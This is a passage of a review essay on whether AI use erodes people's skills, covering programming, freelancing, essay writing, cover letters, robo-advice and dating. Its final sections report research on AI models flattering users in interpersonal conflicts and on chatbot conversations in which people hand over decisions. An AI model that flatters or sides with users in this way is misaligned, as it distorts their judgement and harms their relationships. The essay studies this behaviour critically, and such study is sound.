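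Yao looked for a similar split among 10,419 programmers on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for habits that it might produce, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, programmers who showed more of these habits improved slightly less. A typical difference in habits went with a shortfall of about 6% of the average gain. There was no clear link among programmers who had reached elite contests that ban AI. Among those who started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a larger shift towards the same habits went with somewhat higher team scores.

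He attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI and so keep out people who let it do their practice for them. The data are consistent with his explanation, but the habits could have other causes. A programmer who picks easier problems will also solve more of them on the first attempt, and will probably improve more slowly whether or not she uses AI.

Newcomers can also lose practice without using the technology themselves. Yao cites Matthew Beane's research on robotic surgery, in which the expert surgeon controls the operation from a console and needs less help from trainees. The usual way of learning stopped working, though some trainees found other ways.

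### From producing to checking

Many professionals now spend less time producing work and more time correcting what an AI has produced. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) argues that freelancers feel the effects first. A company that used to hire a writer now gets a draft from a chatbot, then pays a freelancer less than before to fix it. The writer corrects the chatbot's errors during hours she would once have spent writing. Freelancers mostly learn through paid work and have no employer to train them, so in Rajpal's view they lose their skills and their income together. As AI improves, it will need less correction, and people who have spent years correcting it will have lost their old skills without gaining new ones.

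The paper states a position and doesn't report an experiment, and its claims have very different kinds of support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Demand for freelance coding, writing and image work has fallen since ChatGPT | Measured in studies that Rajpal cites |
| People pay less for AI-assisted work, even of equal quality | Measured in a study that Rajpal cites |
| Clients hire freelancers to correct AI output, for less money | Freelancers' accounts in Rajpal's unfinished interview study |
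| Freelancers lose skill by correcting instead of producing | Argued |
| AI agents will take over the correcting as well | Predicted |

The claims about money are therefore much better supported than the claim about skill. Pay and skill can change independently, so a translator whose rates have halved may translate as well as ever. Rajpal uses "deskilling" partly to mean a fall in the market value of a skill, which can harm a freelancer without any loss of ability.

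Rajpal's main precedent is translation. Well before ChatGPT, agencies were asking translators to repair machine translations, a job called post-editing, and paying less for it than for translating from scratch. Yet repairing a text that reads well but is wrong can take more care than translating it afresh. Likewise, a plausible-looking bug in code may be harder to find than the function was to write. Tsipursky describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers that shows how easily people miss such errors. On a business problem chosen because the AI was bad at it, people who had the AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

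Careful correction could be good practice. A translator who compares every sentence with the original has to understand both, and may learn from phrases she wouldn't have thought of. She benefits much less if she is paid by the word to skim for obvious mistakes. Low rates push translators towards skimming, so Rajpal may be right about the effect of the market even if correcting isn't harmful in itself. Researchers could test whether post-editing erodes skill by asking translators who have spent years post-editing to translate a text from scratch, and comparing their work with that of equally experienced colleagues who never stopped translating from scratch.

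## Writing with AI and learning to write

People who write an essay or a difficult report often have to work out what they mean as they write, whereas a translator starts with a text whose meaning someone else has already worked out. Many writers conclude that writing is a way of thinking, and that people who have AI write their drafts are also leaving the thinking to it.

Three years before ChatGPT, the technology journalist Mike Elgan (2019) described writing in *Why we shouldn’t let AI write for us* as a cycle in which people put down what they think, notice the mistakes when they read it back, and rewrite until the thought is clear. He expected people who let software write for them to lose the ability to do this and to start basing decisions on superficial impressions. The blog post *Outsourcing thinking* makes the stronger claim that "the words are the meaning". If so, a chatbot can't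 improve the wording of a text without changing the thought.

The stronger claim is too broad. Human editors also change the wording, and writers often find that an edited sentence expresses what they meant better than the original. People also think by talking or drawing, so someone may have done most of her thinking before opening a chatbot. The blog post makes an exception for "functional text", such as recipes and documentation.

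Elgan's version requires only that drafting helps people find the gaps in their thinking. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), a study of students' professional messages, describes how finding gaps could teach students to write. A student drafts a message and checks whether it makes its point in the right tone. If it doesn't, she looks for an example or a template that shows her how to fix it, and so learns something new. If a chatbot writes the message, she may never notice that she had anything to learn.

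If this is right, people who let AI write for them should learn less about their topic, remember less of the text, improve less as writers and have ideas more like everyone else's. Researchers have tested all four predictions, though none of the tests directly measures how well someone thinks.

### Knowledge of the topic

Contractor and Reyes studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. They randomly assigned each student one of three topics: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. Most students knew little about their topic, and had up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay of about 500 words. About half could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab. The others could read and search the web but not use AI. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, they took a longer test and wrote a second essay on the same topic, again without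 help. Nobody had told them to expect the second test or essay.

On the first test, students who had been allowed AI got about 63% of the questions right, compared with 56% for the others. A week later the scores were 54% and 50%. If AI made no difference, a gap as large as the later one would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The students who had been allowed AI also scored a third of a point higher on their second essays, on a ten-point scale, with similar uncertainty.

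Cheating probably inflated the first result. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain roughly in half. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

The two groups studied for about the same time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. They used the chatbot mostly to explain concepts. If anything, they learned more despite writing less, which counts against the first prediction.

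Contractor and Reyes also read the students' chat logs to see who had used AI as a tutor and who had used it to do the work for them. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and the students who had no AI.

| Use of AI | First test | Test a week later | First essay, with AI | Second essay, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tutor (61% of users) | +0.34 | +0.24 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
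| Both (27%) | +0.58 | +0.28 | +0.89 | +0.25 |
| To do the work (9%) | +0.29 | −0.24 | +1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had AI do the work handed in by far the best first essays, but a week later they had no advantage. This fits the erosion argument, though the group had only about six students. A detector also classified 86% of the text in their first essays as AI-generated, so their essays were bound to get worse. A week later they scored slightly below students without AI, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The study therefore suggests that they gained nothing lasting from AI, and it can't show whether they learned less than they would have without it.

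Students who used AI as both a tutor and a writer did at least as well on the tests as those who used it only as a tutor. This fits poorly with the claim that students who let AI write their drafts also let it do their thinking. However, the students chose how to use the chatbot, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Experiments that assign people to use AI in different ways avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, which randomly steered learners towards a particular way of using the same AI tool, for example by having it withhold answers, as Bastani and colleagues did. In four of the six, learners steered away from delegating work to the AI scored higher afterwards, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations.

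Contractor and Reyes explain these results with a model in which a student divides her effort between reading and writing. Both teach her about the topic, and what she learns also improves her essay. A chatbot that answers her questions makes reading more productive. If it also writes the essay, her own knowledge no longer improves the essay, so she has less reason to read. A student who cares only about her mark will therefore learn less, though she could still read as much as before, while one who wants to understand the topic still has a reason to keep working.

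Study time was nearly constant in the experiment, where students had little else to do with their 35 minutes. But it can fall outside the lab, as it did for the Chinese students whom Strömberg and colleagues studied, who finished their homework much faster once they had AI. Contractor and Reyes therefore don't conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

### Brain activity and "cognitive debt"

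*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), a much more famous study, appears to support the claim that people think less when AI writes for them. The researchers divided 54 people into three groups of 18, which wrote essays with a language model, a search engine or no tools. Each person used the same method in three sessions while the researchers recorded their brain activity by electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp.

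The researchers measured *connectivity*, the strength of the statistical relationship between signals at different electrodes. A strong relationship may mean that the brain areas producing the signals are working together. Connectivity was strongest overall in people who wrote without tools and weakest in people who used the language model. The language model users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them accurately.

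The difference in the groups' brain activity is unsurprising. *The Cognitive Debt of Digging Through Preprints* points out that writing an essay involves more typing, while generating one involves more reading and editing. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* compares the result with an older experiment at University College London. When people set an external reminder for a task, a part of the brain that normally reflects future plans became less active. They were offloading the task, which does not show that they had lost the ability to plan.

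*Comment on* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the study, raises statistical objections. By its authors' calculation, a study of this design needs about 159 participants. Kosmyna and colleagues also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without making clear how they chose the pairs or corrected for running so many tests. With that many, some differences will look significant by chance. The researchers then counted the connections that were significantly stronger in one group than in another, but a group with fewer of these connections doesn't necessarily have weaker brain activity overall. The pattern also varied, with the language model group showing stronger connectivity than the search engine group in some frequency bands.

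The results for memory and ownership are easier to interpret. The generation effect would explain why people who hadn't written their sentences had trouble quoting them. Stanković and colleagues object that people who used a search engine also had outside help, yet quoted their essays about as well as people with no tools. But the effect would predict this too, because a search engine doesn't write the sentences. A better objection is that quoting one sentence is a poor test of whether someone understood the essay. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a more useful test, but didn't report the answers.

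These people may have felt little ownership of their essays because they had in fact written less of them. That is evidence that they gave up part of the judgement, but not that they became worse at it. They could also have forgotten the text and still learned the subject. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had been allowed AI knew at least as much about their topics a week later as students who had not.

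The term *cognitive debt* implies that writing with AI harms people later. It adapts a metaphor from software development. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) credits the metaphor to the programmer Ward Cunningham, who introduced it in 1992 to describe teams that save time by releasing immature code and then lose time to its faults. Researchers have since used "cognitive debt" for other losses too, such as a team's declining understanding of its own software. For the original sense to apply, people who had written with AI would have to be worse at writing without it than if they had never used it.

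Only the fourth session of the study by Kosmyna and colleagues could show whether earlier AI use affected how people later wrote without it, and only 18 people completed that session. Participants who had used the language model now wrote without it, and those who had written without tools now used the model. The first group showed reduced brain connectivity in the alpha and beta bands, which the researchers took as a sign of under-engagement. But both groups were writing on topics they had already covered, so they may have needed less effort. Because no comparison group wrote about a familiar topic with the same tool as before, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of earlier AI use from the effect of repetition.

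The evidence on memory in that session is inconsistent. Stanković and colleagues found that the study's results section reports more accurate quoting among people who had just given up AI, while its discussion reports the opposite. The study therefore shows that writing with a language model engages people differently and leaves them less attached to the text, but it doesn't show that they build up cognitive debt.

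Some of the exaggeration came from other people. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists not to write that AI makes people "dumb" or causes "brain damage", because the paper never used those words. But the paper's title does include the word "debt", which suggests lasting harm.

### Learning to write from examples

Kosmyna and colleagues never had all their participants write without AI, so they couldn't compare writing skill across the three groups. Lira, Rogers and colleagues made this comparison in *Coach not crutch* (2025), which reports three large experiments with cover letters. Participants first learned five rules of professional writing, such as using as few words as necessary. Most then practised by rewriting a bad letter. Finally, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI.

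In the first experiment, 2,238 people practised with an AI tool, practised alone or skipped the practice. The tool instantly rewrote the letter to follow the five rules, and people could edit its version. Those who used the tool typed only about a quarter as much as those who practised alone, but the letters they wrote afterwards scored 0.38 standard deviations higher. The advantage was just as large the next day.

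When Lira and colleagues described the experiment to 150 other people, 65% wrongly expected practising alone to teach more than practising with AI. In Contractor and Reyes's study, by contrast, students without AI overestimated its benefit. They guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by about 25 percentage points, but the real gain was about 4.

In the third experiment, Lira and colleagues showed some participants a letter that the AI had rewritten but did not let them edit it. These people typed nothing during practice but improved as much as those who had used the tool, so the benefit seems to have come from seeing a good example. Someone who has never compared a long-winded cover letter with a short one will find it hard to apply a rule like "less is more", and may just write another long-winded letter if she practises alone.

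This is consistent with the finding that effort makes learning last, because effort helps most when people know what they are trying to do. The student in *Delegating Before Learning* also looks for an example when her draft fails. Lira's participants didn't have to search for one, because the AI gave them a version of the letter they were working on. In the second experiment, with 2,997 people, those who had revised a letter with the AI later wrote better letters than those who had looked for examples and tips on Google.

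Some participants in that experiment got a rewritten letter and comments from one of 49 professional editors, who averaged 25 years of experience. People who had used the AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on the final test than those who had an editor's help. But the scores came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rated how well each letter followed the five rules that the AI tool was built to apply. When people instead chose which of two letter writers they would rather interview, the two groups did equally well. So the experiment is better evidence that AI examples can match an editor's help than that they can surpass it.

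Practising alone was also a weak comparison. People did it for about four minutes, and a day later they wrote no better than people who hadn't practised at all. A course in which students write every week and discuss their drafts with a teacher might teach far more than either form of practice. The experiments don't show what happens to someone who uses the tool for every letter, since participants used it only once.

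Lira and colleagues doubt that examples would work as well in mathematics or programming, where a finished answer often doesn't show how someone reached it. This may explain why their results differ from those of Bastani and colleagues, whose students learned less with an open chatbot. Readers can see most of what makes a cover letter good in the finished text. An essay falls in between, because readers can see its structure and style but not the arguments the writer considered and dropped. Lira's participants also started with a letter that already had content, so they didn't have to decide what to say. The experiments are good evidence about learning to edit, but they hardly test whether writing is a way of thinking.

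It is also unclear how far such lessons carry over to other kinds of writing, because every test used cover letters. In *Enhancing Procedural Writing Through Personalized Example Retrieval* (2026), people who practised writing recipes also got better at writing instructions for assembling furniture. All five groups improved, whichever method they used, so the improvement can't be credited to one kind of example.

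### Better stories that are more alike

Even if AI helps each writer, it may make their work more similar. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found an early example in fiction, where help from AI made stories better individually but more alike as a collection. If a chatbot suggests a story about a lighthouse keeper with a secret to a hundred people who are short of ideas, many of them may write a better story than they would have alone, but a magazine editor would receive many stories with the same premise. Each writer has little reason to refuse the suggestion, because she doesn't see the other stories.

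Later studies have reached different results. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Meincke and colleagues (2025) in which AI reduced the variety of ideas in brainstorming. They also cite Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study, in which customer support agents became more alike. This was partly a benefit because the novices were becoming more like the best agents. *PAUSE* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used an image search or no aid, and often copied details from the AI's pictures.

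In their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes did not find that access to AI made students' essays more alike. They used a language model to represent each essay's content as a list of numbers, then calculated how similar the essays were, with 1 meaning identical. Essays by students without AI averaged 0.788, and access to AI raised this by 0.003, with a margin of error running from a slight decrease to an increase of just under 0.02. Essays answering the same question were about 0.07 more similar than essays answering different questions on the same topic. Even the top of the margin of error is well below that, so a large effect is unlikely.

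To explain why AI did not make the essays measurably more alike, they suggest that essay questions are open-ended, whereas support work has correct answers and brainstormers tend to adopt the same AI suggestions. But stories are more open-ended than essays on carbon capture, and AI made stories more alike. A more likely explanation is how students used the chatbot. Most asked it to explain things, and fewer than a third had it draft any text, so it often could not have supplied the main idea. Students on the same topic also had the same introductory reading and one of two essay questions. Their essays were already so similar that AI may have had little variety left to remove. The measure could also miss changes in style or in the order of an argument. Kosmyna and colleagues likewise found that essays resembled each other within every group, including the group that wrote without tools.

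Researchers could test this explanation by giving some writers an AI's suggestions before they choose an idea and others only afterwards. If the suggestions cause the sameness, stories by writers who chose their own idea first should stay varied.

Similar writing also doesn't necessarily mean that writers have lost imagination. A writer who takes the lighthouse from a chatbot might have thought of something stranger without it, and may still be able to. In Contractor and Reyes's second session, when nobody had AI, essays by students who had been allowed to use it earlier were no more alike than the other students' essays, but half an hour with a chatbot was unlikely to have changed how they think. None of these studies followed writers who had taken their ideas from AI for years.

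## Investing and dating decisions

People write cover letters to get interviews, and most people invest to make money. In *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing* (2016), Danaher gives a simpler example of a task that people value only for its result. When friends split a restaurant bill, they want the right answer, and nobody is worse off if a phone does the arithmetic. Daters want a result too, but much of the point of dating is taking part in it.

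Handing decisions to AI should therefore be easier to defend in investing than in dating. Researchers have tested whether automated advice leaves people better or worse at managing money on their own, but they have hardly tested whether AI makes people worse at dating.

### Robo-advice

A *robo-adviser* is a program that recommends or manages investments. It typically asks a client when she will need her money and how large a loss she could bear, then spreads the money across a mix of funds. As prices change, the mix drifts from the plan, so the program *rebalances* it by selling some of what has risen and buying more of what has fallen. Some robo-advisers rebalance automatically, while others send recommendations that the client can ignore.

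D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied a robo-adviser that leaves the final decision to the client. Clients who had owned too few stocks spread their money more widely after adopting it, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned better returns. Those who were already well diversified traded more but did no better on average.

In the working paper, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi report that the tool also reduced three common errors, though it didn't eliminate them. One was the *disposition effect*, the tendency to sell shares that have risen in price and keep those that have fallen. Suppose a woman paid £50 for a share that now trades at £30. What she paid doesn't affect what the share will do next, so she should ask whether the £30 would do better elsewhere. Many people instead wait for the price to recover. The tool also made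 clients less likely to chase recent trends or to trade only the best and worst performers in their portfolios.

These clients had chosen to use the tool, and they were more active and had more money invested than those who hadn't, so they may have differed in other ways too. They also still had the tool when the researchers measured their errors. If a client sold her losing shares, her account wouldn't show whether she had understood the mistake or was accepting whatever trades the program suggested.

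### What borrowers and investors learn

An experiment on debt comes closest to the comparison between Ana and Ben. Debt makes a cleaner test than shares because the best repayment plan doesn't depend on how much risk someone will accept or what they expect the market to do. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial services in the UK, gave 3,423 British adults a series of repayment problems (Chak, Croxson and colleagues, 2022, *Improving Household Debt Management with Robo-Advice*).

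In one problem, people had £1,000 to divide among three loans: £1,041 at 22.5% interest, £467 at 45.9% and £879 at 49.5%. The best plan is to pay off the loan with the highest rate and put the remaining £121 towards the one at 45.9%. The borrower then owes £28.81 in interest for the month, compared with £45.57 if she puts everything towards the loan with the lowest rate.

Everyone first solved three problems alone. For the next three, some people could get robo-advice, either free or for a price, and some of them also got a short explanation of the principle behind the advice. Everyone then solved three more problems alone. Chak and colleagues measured how much of the possible saving people missed, so the best plan scored 0% and the worst 100%.

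People missed about 22% of the possible saving in the first round. Mistakes of that size would cost an American family with typical credit card debt about $222 a year. Those who took the free advice cut their losses almost to zero, and people who knew least about finance gained the most. The table shows how the groups did when they worked alone.

| Group | Saving missed in the first round | Saving missed in the last round |
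|---|---|---|
| No advice | 21.3% | 18.7% |
| Offered advice | 21.9% | 20.8% |
| Offered advice with explanations | 22.2% | 20.2% |

People who had worked alone throughout improved the most. No group got worse on average, so any loss was never-skilling. Gray (2025), writing for Boston College, reports that people who had received advice still made common mistakes afterwards, such as paying off the smallest balance first because it felt good to finish something.

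The differences are small, however. A rough calculation from the paper's figures suggests that if advice had no effect on learning, a gap as large as the one between the first two groups would still appear by chance about one time in seven. But the experiment may also understate the loss, because the groups offered advice include people who had to bid for it, fewer than a quarter of whom received it. The rest practised on their own in the middle round, much like the people who were never offered help.

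In *Beyond Performance*, Hao, Hu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about BangNiTou, a Chinese robo-adviser that manages part of a user's money. Many users also run an account of their own. The researchers randomly sampled 100,000 people who had signed up in the second half of 2020. After signing up, people spread the money in their own accounts more widely and showed fewer biases than non-users. Their portfolio management improved moderately, by 15–20% of a standard deviation, and their choice of individual funds improved much less.

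People may sign up for a service like this just as they start to take their finances seriously, which could itself improve their investing. To account for this, Hao and colleagues used only the differences in sign-ups that came from advertisements the payment app Alipay had shown to randomly chosen users. The estimated improvement was then even larger. This is fairly strong evidence that the service caused the improvement, although one of the researchers works for Ant Group, which owns BangNiTou jointly with the fund manager Vanguard.

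It is less clear what the users learned. Users who read BangNiTou's quarterly reports bought more of the funds it had bought for them. They could still see its portfolio, so their own accounts don't show what they could have done without it. Copying can teach people something, as Lira and colleagues found with cover letters. But an investor who copies a sensible mix of funds without understanding it will have to copy again when her circumstances change.

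BangNiTou's users also had months to learn and their own money at stake, while Chak's participants saw a few recommendations in a single sitting. Hao and colleagues found that the most active users improved the most, which suggests that repeated use helps. But people who check an app often may already be more eager to learn.

TSE's *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), an interview with Milo Bianchi of the Toulouse School of Economics, describes another encouraging result. Bianchi and Marie Brière followed 38,000 French savers from 2016 to 2021. Just under half subscribed to a robo-adviser that sent alerts and recommendations but left the decisions to them. The others looked into the service and declined it. Subscribers logged in more often, adjusted their savings more and earned higher returns. They also took more risk, which may explain some of the extra return.

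Bianchi and Brière then simulated automatic rebalancing and found that it would have done only slightly better, so savers gave up little by keeping the final say. But when savers rebalanced after an alert, they usually followed the program's recommendation, so they may have been paying more attention without getting any better at choosing. Bianchi considers it an open question whether they gained any lasting skill.

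### Asking a chatbot

None of these programs was a chatbot. A robo-adviser works within a plan its designers have tested, whereas ChatGPT will discuss any investment someone asks about, including a cryptocurrency a relative mentioned.

Estimates of how many investors use chatbots vary widely. In a June 2026 YouGov survey, 14% of Americans who invest without an adviser said they used AI to learn about investments, as did 25% of those in Generation Z. IFA Magazine's *One in four UK retail investors now use AI* reports that 23% of British retail investors use generative AI to help with investment decisions. Crowdfund Insider's *Survey Indicates Majority of Retail Investors Using AI to Guide Decisions* (2026) reports a poll by the website Investing.com in which 24% of 938 American investors said they used AI tools regularly and another 27% occasionally. People who answer polls on an investing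 website are probably keener on such tools than most investors.

People often use AI to inform these decisions without delegating them. *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information* (Blankespoor, Croom and Grant, 2024) reports a survey of 2,175 retail investors, nearly half of whom used generative AI, mainly to gather and interpret information. An investor who asks AI what a bond is, for example, still decides whether to buy one.

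In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on what an AI told them. The survey also found that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information is regulated, and about a third wrongly thought they could get compensation if it went wrong. The FCA warned that general-purpose chatbots carry no such protection and told investors to check the AI's sources and make the final decision themselves.

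Most of these people knew that AI makes mistakes (73%) and that they should check its sources (86%), but Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest that many won't check when an answer sounds right. YouGov also found that 54% of the investors who used AI felt very or extremely confident about managing their money, compared with 35% of all those without an adviser. Using AI may have made them more confident, or confident people may be quicker to try it, but in either case their confidence doesn't show whether they invest well.

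### Whether poor judgement is worth keeping

Deskilling is usually worrying because people lose something good, but anyone who loses the costly habit of holding on to a losing share for years is better off. Chak and colleagues point out that borrowers have little reason to learn to calculate interest if a cheap program gets it right every time.

This reply works well for the debt problems, where one answer is best for everyone. Most investment decisions also depend on what the money is for. A couple who need a deposit for a house in two years should take much less risk than a 30-year-old saving for retirement, even if they have the same amount to invest. A program can collect this information, but its plan will only be as good as investors' answers. To answer well, they have to know what they want and have some idea of how it would feel to lose a third of their savings.

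They also have to recognise bad advice. Chak and colleagues note that lenders profit from customers who repay slowly, so a bank has little reason to offer a tool that helps them repay faster. Hao and colleagues suspect that some fund sellers exploit investors' biases instead of correcting them. A client who can't calculate the best portfolio may still know to ask about the fee and notice if it's high. If £10,000 earns 5% a year before fees, it will grow to about £37,000 after 30 years with a 0.5% annual fee, but only about £24,000 with a 2% fee.

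However, people's judgement can be at its worst when they most need it. Bianchi and Brière's savers became much less likely to follow the program's alerts when share prices were falling, which is when disciplined rebalancing matters most. Some may have had good reasons, such as fear of losing their jobs, but others probably panicked. A saver who knows that she panics could sensibly use her judgement in advance and let the program make later rebalancing decisions automatically.

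*The Perils of Declining Judgment in the Age of AI* (2026), a CFA Institute opinion essay for investment professionals, makes a stronger case for keeping people involved. It argues that AI should broaden the evidence for a decision without replacing the person who interprets it, and warns that relying on AI could erode expertise. But its evidence of lost ability comes from studies of students and reasoning puzzles, such as those by Barcaui and by Shaw and Nave, not from studies of investors. Ordinary savers need to keep some judgement mainly so they can set aims and spot bad advice, which takes far less skill than picking shares.

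### AI on dating apps

Dating apps have long used software to decide whose profile a person sees. Now AI can also write the profile and the messages, and apps are relying on it more to decide who meets whom. Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026) reports that Hinge and Grindr are among the apps hoping AI matchmakers will win people back. Bumble has an assistant called Bee, according to PoweredByAI's *Almost half of U.S. singles feel negatively about AI in dating* (2026). Hinge's founder, Justin McLeod, has left to start a new app, Overtone. SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026) covers its launch plans and the rise of "chatfishing", in which people pass off a chatbot's messages as their own.

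South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes an event run by a new app, Known, where guests opened an envelope to find out whom the AI had paired them with. According to The Free Press, Bumble's founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, predicted that people's AI "concierges" might one day date each other and then recommend three people worth meeting. The Free Press writer objected that getting to know someone was the fun part.

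Singles' use of AI for dating has grown quickly. In the dating company Match's annual survey of American singles, 6% said they had used AI in their dating lives, according to Global Dating Insights' *Match Releases 13th Annual 'Singles in America' Study*. Global Dating Insights' *Use of AI in Online Dating Surges 300%* reports that the figure was 26% in the next edition, in 2025, and nearly half among Generation Z. In a February 2026 poll of 1,008 singles, it was 54%. Global Dating Insights' *Arrows Survey* also reports that women were more likely than men to have AI analyse a chat (52% to 39%) and less likely to have it write a pickup line (27% to 41%). Dating companies ran all of these surveys, which used different samples and questions, so the rise from 26% to 54% may partly reflect the change of pollster.

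Even so, many people dislike the idea. Match Group, Match's parent company, surveyed about 1,000 American singles aged 18 to 39 in spring 2026. Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) reports that 47% took a negative view of AI in romantic relationships. Match Group wrote that "efficiency isn't really the point" in dating.

Some kinds of help take over more of the dating than others. The guests with envelopes gave up the choice of whom to meet, but they still had to talk to each other, as on a blind date. Someone who has a chatbot write every reply still chooses whom to meet but gives up much of the process of getting to know them, which also makes the choice harder. A woman can learn about a match from his replies, such as whether he's funny or paid attention to her last message, but she learns much less if a chatbot wrote them. If chatbots wrote both sides of the conversation,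 the two people may arrive at the restaurant knowing little more about each other than what was in their profiles.

### Selinger's argument

Well before ChatGPT, the philosopher Evan Selinger worried about automated romance in *Today's Apps Are Turning Us Into Sociopaths* (2014), for which he interviewed the makers of BroApp. The app sent a man's girlfriend scheduled daily texts so that he didn't have to. It came with 12 ready-made messages and switched itself off in places he marked as "no bro zones", because a text from him while he was at her flat would give him away. Selinger admitted that the app might be a parody but thought its makers' reasoning was common in the technology industry.

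Danaher separates two objections to BroApp. The first is that the app is deceptive, because its makers designed it to hide the automation. A woman who receives "Thinking of you" believes that her boyfriend has just thought of her. The second is that some messages matter mainly because one person is consciously thinking of another and chooses to say so, and a message the app sends while he is thinking about something else lacks that value. This objection applies even if she knows the message was automated.

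If he tells her about the app, he is no longer deceiving her, but the texts are worth much less to her because she knows he probably wasn't thinking of her at four o'clock. Deception can also occur without technology, as when a man writes a loving letter himself and means none of it.

Danaher finds the argument about conscious performance the stronger of the two, but he limits it in several ways. It doesn't apply to tasks like splitting the bill. Even where it does apply, a message can have other kinds of value. A scheduled text might still cheer up a partner before an exam, and the sender may have meant it when scheduling it. People also say loving things automatically without an app, as when someone who isn't fully present ends every phone call with "love you" while looking for their keys.

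People have also long borrowed words for these occasions. Someone who chooses a birthday card with a printed verse has at least thought about which one her sister would like. A chatbot can take over more of that thinking, because it can write about the sister's new job and last summer's holiday without the sender having to remember either. Danaher also thought people would be less responsible for their messages if apps began to generate and send things well outside what their users intended. A chatbot that drafts a message for approval doesn't go that far, although people who approve its drafts without reading them come close to letting it.

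Selinger's argument doesn't depend on skills decaying, because the man with BroApp may still write as well as ever. The writer Andy Masley, who defends much outsourcing of thought, also makes an exception for acts that express care for someone.

Danaher describes a broader version of the argument that does involve ability. On this view, people develop virtues such as thoughtfulness and generosity by acting on them, so someone who automates his kindness will become less kind. This causal claim could be false, since a man whose phone reminds him of his mother's birthday may call her more often and become more attentive.

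### Advice that takes the user's side

People also ask chatbots for advice about their existing relationships. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied *sycophancy*, AI models' tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had voted that the writer was in the wrong in all of these posts, but on average the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.

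Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments to test how such answers affect people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read either a flattering answer or one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with an AI that the researchers had made either flattering or more frank.

In the live conversations, people who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves about one point out of seven more in the right. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, at about two points and one and a half points respectively. People rated the flattering answers as better, put more trust in the AI that gave them, and were more willing to use it again.

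The researchers assigned people to each AI at random, so the difference between the AIs' answers very probably caused the difference in attitudes. But no comparison group discussed their conflict with a friend or thought it over alone, so the experiments can't show whether flattering AI makes people more stubborn than they would otherwise be. The frank AI might instead have made people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues also measured only people's intentions immediately after the experiment, not whether they ever apologised. And the conflicts people recalled were often ambiguous, so some people who were unwilling to apologise may have had good reason.

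The flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which suggests how the flattery works. Someone who asks it about a row with her boyfriend may hear a great deal about her own feelings and little about why he was upset. That would distort her judgement of the quarrel, but the experiments didn't test whether people also get worse at seeing the other side when they think for themselves.

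### Conversations in which people hand over decisions

For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to analyse 1.5 million real-world conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic. The team looked for conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning those that could lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt the AI's moral judgements as their own, or hand over decisions and actions that should reflect their own values.

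About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate level of it, the highest rate of any subject, compared with less than 1% for software development. Each of the three kinds occurred in severe form in fewer than one in a thousand of all conversations.

In one group of conversations, people returned dozens of times for ready-to-send romantic messages, with emojis and instructions such as "wait 3-4 hours". They accepted the wording with little or no change. In about 50 cases, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted or coached them to write. Many later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

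This is good evidence that some people delegate intimate decisions almost completely. The 8% figure is harder to interpret because it covers all three kinds of risk, so it includes people who asked Claude whether their partner was a narcissist as well as those who asked it for a script. It also measures the potential for harm, and most of these people may have been happy with the outcome. The AI classifier was within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, so a one-level error could turn a mild case into a moderate one. Sharma and colleagues may also have undercounted regret, since they could detect it only when people expressed it to Claude, and someone who blames Claude for a break-up may never return to say so.

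According to the description of the scripted conversations, also produced by an AI, people went on "without developing independent communication capacity", but a transcript can't establish that. It shows that someone asked for a message, not whether she could have written one herself or talks easily to people she meets. Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from deskilling. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without being disempowered. Losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, know what they value or act on those values.

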